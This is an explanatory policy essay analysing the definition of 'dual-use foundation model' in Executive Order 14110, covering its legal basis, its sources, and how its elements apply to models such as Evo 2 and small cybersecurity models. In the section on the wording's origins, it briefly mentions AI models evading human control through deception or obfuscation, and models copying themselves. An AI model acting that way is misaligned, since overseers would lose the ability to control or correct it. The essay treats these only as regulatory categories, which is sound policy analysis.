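# The definition of "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110

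## The 2023 order and where its wording came from

President Joe Biden created the legal category "dual-use foundation model" in *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It covers large, general-purpose AI models that perform well at certain dangerous tasks, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order required companies developing such models to report to the federal government on their training plans, security and test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its wording remained in agency documents and congressional bills that had copied it.

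### What an executive order can require

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it with another order. It can create a new duty for a private company only if an existing statute gives the executive branch that power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that most agency regulations also need an existing statute, because agencies generally get their rulemaking power from Congress.

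Nearly all of the commands in Executive Order 14110 go to the heads of agencies. The order only encourages action by independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which a president has less power to direct. Where it reaches private firms, it names a statute. For AI developers, that statute is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply for national defense. For cloud-computing providers with foreign customers, it is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The closing provisions say that the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court against the government, so a citizen could not have relied on it to sue for the classification of a particular model.

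Companies covered by the definition only had to give the government information, as Paul Scharre pointed out three days after the signing in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre noted that the order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, and did not say what would happen if officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate.

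### The text of section 3(k)

An AI model is the part of a computer system that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs the model on example data, measures how wrong the output is, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished parameters, stored as a file, are the model's weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does.

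The definition is in section 3(k) of the White House order. An AI model belongs to the category if it meets five elements:

1. it "is trained on broad data";
2. it "generally uses self-supervision", meaning training in which the data supplies its own answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text;
3. it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters", with no upper limit;
4. it "is applicable across a wide range of contexts", as opposed to doing a single job;
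5. it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks of a dangerous kind.

The dangerous tasks are those that seriously threaten security, economic security, or public health or safety. The order has three examples of how a task might do so:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
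- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", where a vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use and the targets are many and varied;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The words "such as" introduce the three examples, so a model that poses some other serious danger could also meet the definition. The sentence after the examples adds that models "meet this definition even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the government's official printing, this sentence stands on its own below the examples, so it applies to the whole definition and not just to the example about human control.

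A single "and" joins the five elements, so a model has to meet all of them. This excludes some models that a reader might expect the definition to cover. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Although this system is fairly clearly dangerous, section 3(k) does not cover it, because its data was narrow and it did one job. A text model with 7 billion parameters would be too small, even if it turned out to be extremely good at hacking. A model with 500 billion parameters would also be excluded if it could do nothing dangerous and nobody could easily make it dangerous.

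Section 3 has 33 definitions, including ones for "crime forecasting" and "watermarking", but none for "broad data", "self-supervision", "parameter" or "foundation model". The closest is "model weight", which the order defines as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine its outputs, without defining what counts as a parameter.

How much such gaps matter depends on whether each element of the definition is clear and enforceable. An element is *clear* if a developer can tell, preferably before training, whether a model meets it. It is *enforceable* if a regulator can check it with obtainable evidence and defend the result in court. An element can meet one standard and not the other. For example, a developer knows its model's exact parameter count, but a regulator may have no way to learn it unless the developer has to disclose it.

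A company that must report its training plans needs to know before training whether the duty applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sorts possible elements of a definition by whether they can be assessed that early. Developers can estimate technical inputs, such as the computing power for a training run, in advance, and others can verify them afterward. Capabilities generally can't be measured until the model exists, and even then "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks are much harder to establish with certainty than a count. Companies that are unsure whether they are covered may comply unnecessarily or fail to comply by accident. Section 3(k) uses both technical inputs and capabilities.

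An agency's definition has also become harder to defend in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now give that reading weight only to the extent that it persuades them. Congress can still protect a definition by expressly telling an agency to write one, but it had not done so for dual-use foundation models. The instruction to the Commerce Department came from the president.

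### Where the order used the term

Outside section 3(k), the term occurs in three provisions of the White House order:

- **Section 4.1, testing guidelines.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. It also had to produce guidance on managing the safety of dual-use foundation models and on secure practices for developing them.
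- **Section 4.2, company reporting.** Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to. The reports had to cover training activities and the security around them, who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce settled the technical conditions, a threshold of computing power decided which models the duty reached.
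- **Section 4.6, open-weight models.** Commerce had 270 days to consult the public about dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download, and to report to the president on their risks and benefits.

Only the reporting provision put a burden on companies, and a vague definition causes the most trouble there. NIST can write sensible testing advice without knowing exactly which models the definition covers, but a company lawyer deciding whether to file a report has to know if a particular model is covered. The rest of the order doesn't use the term. The rules for cloud providers use a separate category, large models that could help malicious hackers, and section 5.2 directs the Energy Department to help build "foundation models" for science, a phrase the order doesn't define.

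### Where the wording came from

The order gives no source for the wording of section 3(k), so the evidence for where it came from is the wording it shares with other documents and the dates of those documents. That evidence is very strong for some parts of the definition.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They used it for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt, for example by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". They wanted a name for a change in how engineers built AI, from training a separate model for each job to training one big model on general data that others could adapt to many jobs. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished, a base for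 other people to build on. Researchers still use the definition, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) repeats its three features of broad data, self-supervision and adaptability.

The order's elements on broad data, self-supervision and range of use are the Stanford definition with small changes. The order takes self-supervision out of parentheses and makes it a separate item, drops "at scale", and keeps the word "generally", which is odd in a list of requirements. It also changes a model that people can *adapt* to many tasks into one that is *applicable* in many contexts, which loses the idea that the model is unfinished. A raw model that is of little use until somebody fine-tunes it fits the Stanford wording easily and the order's wording less well.

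Bommasani and colleagues do not require a foundation model to be a minimum size or to pose a danger. One of their standard examples is BERT, a language model that Google used to improve its search results. They also mention two OpenAI models, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. Only the second would meet the order's minimum size.

"Dual-use" is much older and comes from export control, the law on what firms may send abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2001) calls it a "convenient term" for items with both civil uses and military or other strategic ones. The current rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations), adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress wrote a similar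 definition into statute, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, and added law enforcement. The bureau, known as BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. It administers these rules and later ran the order's reporting scheme.

The order took only the label "dual-use" from export control. Whether a model has civilian or military uses doesn't affect whether it meets the definition in section 3(k). In the export-control sense, almost any capable language model is dual-use, since a school can use it to draft lesson plans and an army can use it to draft orders. The order's category is far narrower because it requires high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. The label also fits the definition's third example badly, because a model that deceives the people in charge of it may be dangerous without anyone putting it to use.

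The order's list of harms comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Act covers systems so vital that their loss would gravely weaken "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or several of these at once. Section 3(k) repeats this list word for word. The drafters knew the source, because section 3(i), two entries earlier, cites the same definition, which is now in the U.S. Code on govinfo, the government's publishing site. But they changed the words before the list. The 2001 Act describes what would happen if a system such as a power grid or water supply failed, while the order requires only a "serious risk" and does not define how likely or how large a harm must be to count as serious.

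In July 2023, three months before the order, Anderljung and colleagues combined the idea of a foundation model with a test of danger. The 24 authors, from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks, proposed rules for "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at grave risk. They quote the Stanford definition in their first footnote, so the White House drafters may have taken it from this paper rather than from the original.

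In the same month, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists dangers that the companies would test for. Together, the paper and the commitments account for nearly all of the order's three examples.

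| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Systems that "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" |
| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | Systems that "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
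| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | Models that can copy themselves |
| Not among the order's examples | Persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals | Bias and discrimination; control of physical systems |

In the weapons example, the mention of non-experts and the word "synthesize" match the paper, while the barrier to entry and the steps of acquiring and using a weapon match the commitments. Only the commitments mentioned radiological weapons, and neither source mentioned nuclear weapons. The hacking example combines the paper's word "offensive" with the commitments' reference to discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The example about human control repeats the paper's phrase almost word for word, adding "or oversight". Section 3(k) omits self-replication, but section 4.2 includes it among the subjects on which companies had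 to provide any test results.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others named as the benchmark. Section 3(k) makes no such comparison, so a model already on the market in October 2023 could qualify if it met the five elements. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

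The drafters departed from "Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, in a way that affects the definition's clarity a good deal. "Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately uses "could possess", because many of the practices it proposes would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. Section 3(k) instead uses "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", which describes a model that already exists. The paper also covers modification, in a footnote that counts a foundation model as frontier AI if fine-tuning could make it severely dangerous in some narrow field, but the order added "easily". The word "potential" in section 4.2 partly extends the reporting duty to models whose capabilities are not yet known, but the order gives a company no way to work out which of its planned models have that potential.

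*Frontier AI Regulation* had also said that its own definition was not precise enough for regulation. Its appendix argued that developers should be able to tell whether the rules cover a planned model before building it, and suggested basing the definition on the data, algorithms and computing power that would go into the model. Drawing on the legal literature, it added that a definition should settle particular cases, make sense to non-experts, be easy to apply, and survive technical change. It doubted that "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks were exact enough. Some of its authors would have preferred to define the category by whether a developer was trying to exceed the capabilities of existing models, which avoids having to judge danger first. The appendix also suggested, as one simple option, a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The order uses the loose wording in section 3(k)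 and the 10^26 figure in its interim test for reporting.

The minimum of tens of billions of parameters and the safeguards sentence in section 3(k) have no counterpart in any of these texts. The Stanford authors gave parameter counts but set no minimum, Anderljung and colleagues wanted to measure computing power, and the companies compared new models with old ones. The order does not explain why it uses parameters or why it sets that number. Both July documents discuss people getting around safeguards, but neither has a rule that safeguards do not affect whether a model is in the category. Under the order, a company could not take its model out of the category by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

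Of the two additions, the parameter floor is much easier to apply. Developers choose the number of parameters before training starts, so the floor is one of the simplest elements for them to check, although "tens of billions" is imprecise. The safeguards sentence makes the capability element harder to check, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is no longer enough to exclude it from the definition. A tester has to find out what the model could do if it did not refuse.

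## Broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of contexts

Broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of contexts are the elements of section 3(k) that describe the type of model, apart from its size and dangers. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini easily meet all three. The wording matters more for large and possibly dangerous models that are not chatbots, such as one that analyzes and generates DNA sequences.

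### Broad data

Engineers use "broad data" loosely to mean training material that nobody assembled for a single task. In pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general knowledge, developers feed it "massive amounts of diverse data", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the amount at around 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for leading models, mostly from internet text.

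The order doesn't say what makes data "broad". It sets no minimum number of tokens and lists no subjects or formats. The word could mean a lot of data, data on many subjects, or data in many formats, such as text, images and sound. The format reading is the weakest, because "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", the Stanford paper the phrase comes from, counts text-only models such as GPT-3. Variety of subject seems closest to the paper's meaning, since it contrasts these models with ones built for a single job.

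Even the variety of subjects in a dataset is hard to judge when a machine wrote the data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes a set of language models trained only on synthetic text, which is text written by other models. The researchers had models turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some smaller sources such as cooking guides, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning in eight languages. The models trained on this text used at least 80 times fewer training tokens than Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model, but came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. They did much worse on tests that reward wide knowledge of the web.

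It is unclear whether that counts as broad data. The articles cover nearly every subject, because most come from a list that Wikipedia's editors keep of the topics an encyclopedia most needs. But the source text is only about 80 million tokens, and the rest of the training text elaborates on it. These models are too small to be serious candidates for the order's category, but larger developers use synthetic text too. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about two-fifths of it.

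The practice is likely to grow because public text is running short. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that web text would cover only about 10% of the data the next generation of models could best use. Rephrasing adds tokens without adding subjects, so token count is a less reliable measure of how broad the data is than it used to be.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that traits of a dataset other than its size are usually harder to measure, though they can capture things that size misses. Breadth is one of these traits. The developer of a chatbot knows before training that its data is broad, and the developer of a tool that reads chest X-rays knows that its data is not, but the developer of anything in between has to guess. The "broad data" element is also hard to enforce. A regulator could demand a list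 of the datasets, but the order gives no standard for judging it, and a company with its own reasonable reading of the term would have a fair chance in court.

### Self-supervision

Self-supervision is a much more exact term. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The ship sailed into the harbor." The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives the actual next word, "harbor", a probability of 10%, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.10, or about 2.3. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "harbor" more likely. If the model later gives it 20%, the error falls to about 1.6. The same sentence supplies four other exercises, starting with predicting "ship" from "The".

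In supervised training, by contrast, people label the examples, for instance by marking which photographs show a tumor. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists next-token prediction alongside masked training, another form of self-supervision, in which the model fills in tokens hidden anywhere in a sequence.

"Uses self-supervision" would have been clear and enforceable, because a developer chooses its training method in advance and a regulator can check it in the training code. Adding "generally" makes the requirement less clear and harder to enforce. In the Stanford wording, "generally" means that foundation models usually learn this way, so an exception could still be a foundation model. In the order, the subject of "generally uses" is "an AI model", so the more natural reading is that most of that one model's training has to be self-supervised.

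The choice between these readings would decide whether a large general system that learned entirely by trial and error qualifies. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, count MuZero, a small reinforcement-learning system that plays games, as general-purpose AI. A much larger successor might qualify if "generally" describes the type of model, but not if it describes the individual model. If "generally" means most of an individual model's training, someone also has to decide whether to measure that training in computing power, examples or time.

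### Reinforcement learning since 2024

The question became more practical as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike self-supervised learning, this method does not train the model to predict a hidden next word. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

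Caputo argued in 2025 that companies were turning from ever larger pre-training runs to "reasoning" methods, and that rules built around pre-training would become less effective as a result. If reinforcement learning made up most of a model's training, its developer could argue that the model no longer "generally uses self-supervision" and so falls outside the order's definition.

Published figures suggest that this was still some way off in 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the training compute for Olmo 3, a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base of the 32-billion-parameter version took 1,120,912 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip), of which about 1.05 million went to pre-training. The last stages of turning the base into a reasoning model, mainly reinforcement learning, took another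 96,561, or about 8% of the total. Pre-training therefore made up roughly 86% of the final training run, so the model comfortably meets the self-supervision criterion.

That margin depends on what one counts. Experiments and failed runs used 82% of the chip time for the whole Olmo 3 family. The final runs accounted for about 31% of all the computing spent on pre-training, but only 7 to 9% of that spent on reinforcement learning, so counting the experiments and failed runs would raise reinforcement learning's weight relative to pre-training about fourfold. What counts as training is also likely to be disputed, because 87% of the energy in those last stages for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model went into generating attempts, during which a model's parameters don't change.

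Two papers that are more theoretical support the same conclusion as the Olmo figures, but they are weaker evidence. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks for the best way to split a fixed computing budget. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model with three stages of training. The best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Pre-training gets the largest share, but that could be less than half, which would fail a test of "most". Neither result is strong evidence of how a leading company divides its computing. Morrison and colleagues say developers report almost none of the costs that their study measured, so a regulator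 would have to demand the training records.

Synthetic data can also make it unclear whether training counts as self-supervised. In *It's All Training*, the model learns by predicting the next token, so the arithmetic is the same as in the ship example. But most of the text is questions with worked answers, written by other models for this training. When engineers train on such pairs in a later stage, they call it supervised fine-tuning. The PleIAs researchers put everything into one stage and report no supervised fine-tuning. Two lawyers who agree on these facts could still classify the training differently, one calling all of it self-supervised and the other calling most of it supervised.

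The element therefore works in practice for language models like Olmo, and a regulator with access to training records could enforce it. But it is less clear than it looks, and a company that wanted to argue that the definition doesn't cover its model would start with the word "generally".

### A wide range of contexts

The order doesn't define "context," which could mean tasks, industries, subjects or kinds of user. Barrett and colleagues use a more workable test for a general-purpose system. It must be able to handle many different jobs, or be adaptable to them, including some that nobody deliberately trained it for. A tester would at least know what to look for, and the test excludes fixed-purpose systems, such as ones built only to recognize voices. The order has no similar test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, repeated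 the order's definition in its *Glossary* without adding a measure for any of these three elements.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem. As Caputo quotes it, the Act covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Tasks are easier to count than contexts, and "competently" sets a minimum quality, but Caputo still finds it unclear whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would qualify. Caputo expects the Act's computing threshold to settle most cases in practice. The order requires broad data, whereas *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that under the Act the quality or size of a dataset is only one factor in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

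The phrase "wide range of contexts" is clear enough to classify most models. Developers know beforehand whether they are building a chatbot or a voice recognizer, and a regulator can test the finished model on a variety of tasks. The phrase is unclear for a model that does many tasks within one field.

### Evo 2 as a hard case

Evo 2 is that kind of model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released it with the chipmaker NVIDIA in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so no official had to classify it under the order. It works like a language model, except that its text is DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called nucleotides.

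Evo 2 is large for a biology model. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, puts it at 40 billion parameters and 2.25 × 10^24 training operations. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports over 9.3 trillion nucleotides of training data from more than 128,000 genomes, along with DNA sequenced from mixed samples of organisms. NVIDIA gives a slightly lower figure of 8.85 trillion, from 15,032 genomes of organisms such as animals and plants and 113,379 of simpler ones such as bacteria.

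Evo 2 easily meets the self-supervision criterion because it learned by predicting the next nucleotide, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* explains. It is a purer example of self-supervision than a chatbot that has also had a long course of reinforcement learning. Evo 2 also meets the minimum of tens of billions of parameters.

Whether Evo 2's training data is broad depends on what "broad" means. The data is broad in quantity, since *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* puts Evo 2 on the same scale as the most powerful text models. It is plainly not broad in format. Its subject matter would look broad to a biologist, who would see bacteria, plants and people in it, but almost anyone else would see only DNA.

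The same split affects its range of uses. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from 2026, describes researchers using the model to estimate the risk of Alzheimer's disease from gene variants, to classify mutations in farm animals, and to help predict how DNA folds inside a cell. The institute's team fine-tuned it to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Arc's chief technology officer compared Evo 2 to the core of an operating system, on which others can build many applications. That is very close to the Stanford idea of a foundation model. But NVIDIA's technical page, *arc / evo2-40b*, specifies a DNA sequence as the input, with an optional label for the species, and a DNA sequence as the output, so Evo 2 can't write a letter or fix a computer program. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* classes such models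 as "general-purpose biological sequence models", a name that supports both the argument that their uses are broad and the argument that they are limited to one domain.

Leaving such models out could matter a lot. Hopkins argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known biological weapon, while some biological models could also make the worst possible weapon worse, by helping to create a pathogen that existing medicines can't stop. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes a similar distinction and warns that policies designed around chatbots may do little about these tools. The order's example of a biological danger, lowering the barrier for non-experts, describes the chatbot risk, but the words "such as" leave room for the risk of worse weapons.

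None of this makes Evo 2 dangerous. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When they tested it for misuse, its output for the proteins of harmful viruses was "effectively random". But anyone can download the weights, and whether someone could easily train the missing knowledge back in is a harder question that falls under the capability element.

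Section 4.2 shows that the drafters wanted to reach biological models. Its interim reporting test set a much lower computing threshold, 10^23 operations, for models using "primarily biological sequence data". The test covers "any model" above its thresholds, so it applies whether or not a biological model can meet section 3(k). One can argue that a biological model must be able to meet section 3(k), since the reporting duty was for potential dual-use foundation models, but the wording alone better supports the view that the test doesn't depend on this. Evo 2 probably fails "wide range of contexts", and it is unclear whether it meets "broad data".

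Adding text to biological training data makes the data broader and the model's uses wider, so the model fits section 3(k) better. It also means that the data is no longer "primarily" biological, so the lower reporting threshold stops applying. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained mainly on text but also on protein and gene databases. By Epoch AI's estimate, a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model on data that includes all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still not have to report it. Developers could therefore be exempt from reporting a mixed model that meets the definition, yet have to report a pure DNA model that does not.

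### What the three elements excluded

These elements excluded no important general-purpose language models, but they excluded narrow systems, including dangerous ones like the toxic-molecule generator described earlier. They probably also excluded large biological models, which was the most important exclusion.

While the order was in force, the interim test largely made up for this. It would have covered the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, for example, if the model's developers had not been in China. That model finished training in June 2023 with 100 billion parameters and used about six times the computing in the lower threshold. But the lower threshold is in section 4.2, so a document that borrows only section 3(k), as NTIA's glossary did, omits it. Someone applying the glossary's definition to Evo 2 would probably conclude that it is not a dual-use foundation model.

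## At least tens of billions of parameters

The minimum size is the only number in section 3(k), and it is vague. "Tens of billions" could start at 10 billion, or at 20 billion because "tens" is plural. Since a model has to meet all five elements of the definition, the minimum size can only exclude models. Its value therefore depends on which models it excluded and whether any of them were dangerous.

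### Ten billion or twenty

The higher reading fits ordinary English better, since someone who says that tens of people came to a meeting doesn't mean eleven. But the published readings favor the lower one. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists the order's minimum as 10 billion. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's July 2024 report on open-weight models, mentions "the 10B parameter threshold" in passing. Neither gives a reason. NTIA was advising the president, not writing a rule, so its reading didn't determine which minimum applied to companies.

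Whether "tens of billions" means at least 10 billion or at least 20 billion affected few well-known models in October 2023. The newly released Mistral 7B was below both thresholds. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B were far above both, and GPT-4 almost certainly was too, though OpenAI had not published its size. The difference mattered for models such as Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B, which meets the 10-billion threshold but not the 20-billion one. Meta had also released a 70-billion-parameter version, which exceeds both.

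The order added the parameter floor to the usual idea of a foundation model. NTIA used "foundation model" as a synonym for the order's category, but noted that the wider AI community uses the term without requiring tens of billions of parameters. A 2023 House bill set a lower floor. The order's floor excludes smaller models, while Recital 98 of the EU AI Act uses a parameter count to help include them, since a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data with large-scale self-supervision, should count as general-purpose.

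### Why size seemed a fair proxy

The drafters had decent reasons to associate size with danger. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the belief to research on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. Researchers at Baidu, and later at OpenAI, found that performance improved predictably as these inputs grew. Others reported "emergent abilities", which appeared only in large models and were hard to predict from the performance of smaller ones. If a dangerous skill might appear suddenly above some size, it makes sense to watch the models above that size. Recent models also seemed to fit the belief, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could do far more.

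The same research also gave a reason to doubt size as a proxy. Work on a family of models called Chinchilla showed that, for a fixed computing budget, there is a best balance between parameters and training text, so a developer could waste computing power on a model that was too big. Leading models then shrank for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, both roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size. Epoch AI did not expect the shrinking to last, and the largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters. Even the smaller leading models were at least ten times the higher reading of the floor, so the problem with using size as a proxy concerned models smaller than these.

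### How small models improved

Developers began training small models for much longer. Gupta and colleagues collected estimates of 6.3 × 10^24 training operations for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon-180B, which is more than twice as big. Since training operations grow with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, the smaller model must have learned from roughly four times as much text. A developer pays for the longer training once and then saves money every time someone uses the smaller model.

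Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", also helped. In the earlier example of the ship that sailed into the harbor, a student in ordinary training learns only that the next word was "harbor". A teacher might give "harbor" a probability of 60%, "port" 25% and "bay" 10%, and the student learns to reproduce all these probabilities, which carry much more information than one word. In a simpler version, the student trains on text generated by the teacher.

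That simpler version overlaps with a third change, better data, because larger models now generate much of that data. The PleIAs models described earlier, which were trained entirely on synthetic text, came close to a comparable model's scores on some tests with far fewer training tokens.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the combined effect as "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly twelvefold increase per year.

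In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organization RAND, found a similar figure using scores from more than 5,000 open models on six general tests. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold fall reduces the size needed for a given level of performance from 100 billion parameters to 10 billion, or from 70 billion to 7 billion, which is below both readings of the floor. The result calls for some caution because developers can tune models to public tests, as Puri acknowledges, and 35% was a middling score on a leaderboard where the best model scored 52%.

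Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can pack reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but that an arbitrary fact, such as the year a particular museum opened, still has to be stored. Earlier experiments put a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. On those figures, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold 8 to 16 billion bits, and one with 20 billion can hold 40 to 80 billion, however good the training is.

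Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for skills, newer models' scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month compared with older models of the same size. Li found a tenth of that gain across 100 open-weight models, too little to distinguish from zero.

A model's size is still a fair proxy for how many obscure facts it has learned, but a poor one for how well it reasons. Whether knowledge or reasoning matters more probably depends on the danger. Finding a software flaw seems to depend mostly on reasoning skill. Making a pathogen may depend more on obscure knowledge, which would favor large models, although a small model connected to a search engine can look up many of the facts it lacks.

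### Small models on cyber and biology tests

The clearest results for models below the floor come from cybersecurity. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters from the networking company Cisco. Cisco started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had already been trained further on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then trained the model on about two million worked examples, generated with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and finished with reinforcement learning.

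The small model scored 69.1% on CTIBench-MCQA, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions about cyber threats. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model from December 2024 with 70 billion parameters, scored 69.2%. On CTIBench-RCM, where a model reads the description of a known software flaw and names the underlying type of weakness, the small model scored 75.3%, higher than any other model in the study.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that CyberPal 2.0, whose 14 billion parameters fall between the two readings, averaged 81.76% on a suite of security tests. That was the highest average in a comparison that included DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024 with 685 billion parameters.

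These tests mostly measure the knowledge and judgment of a security analyst. The order's example was "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and a model can classify known flaws very well without being able to break into a system. The comparisons are also between specialized models and general-purpose ones, so they don't show that a small model can replace a large one for all tasks.

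*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used Cybench, a test much closer to the order's wording. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The study's version divides 40 challenges into 171 smaller tasks, and each model had one attempt per task, with at most five steps. Mayoral-Vilches distilled a larger open model into one with about 4 billion parameters, using about 314 hours on a single graphics chip. The smaller model solved 21.1% of the tasks, up from 7.6% before the specialized training.

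Size still helped a lot within that series of models. A version with 30 billion parameters solved 40.9%, and one with 800 billion solved 56.1%. Comparisons with other companies' models are unreliable because the budget was so tight. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, solved only 29.2% under these rules, which is a poor guide to what it could do with more time. The safest conclusion is that cheap training can nearly triple a small model's hacking score but still leaves it well behind the larger models in its series.

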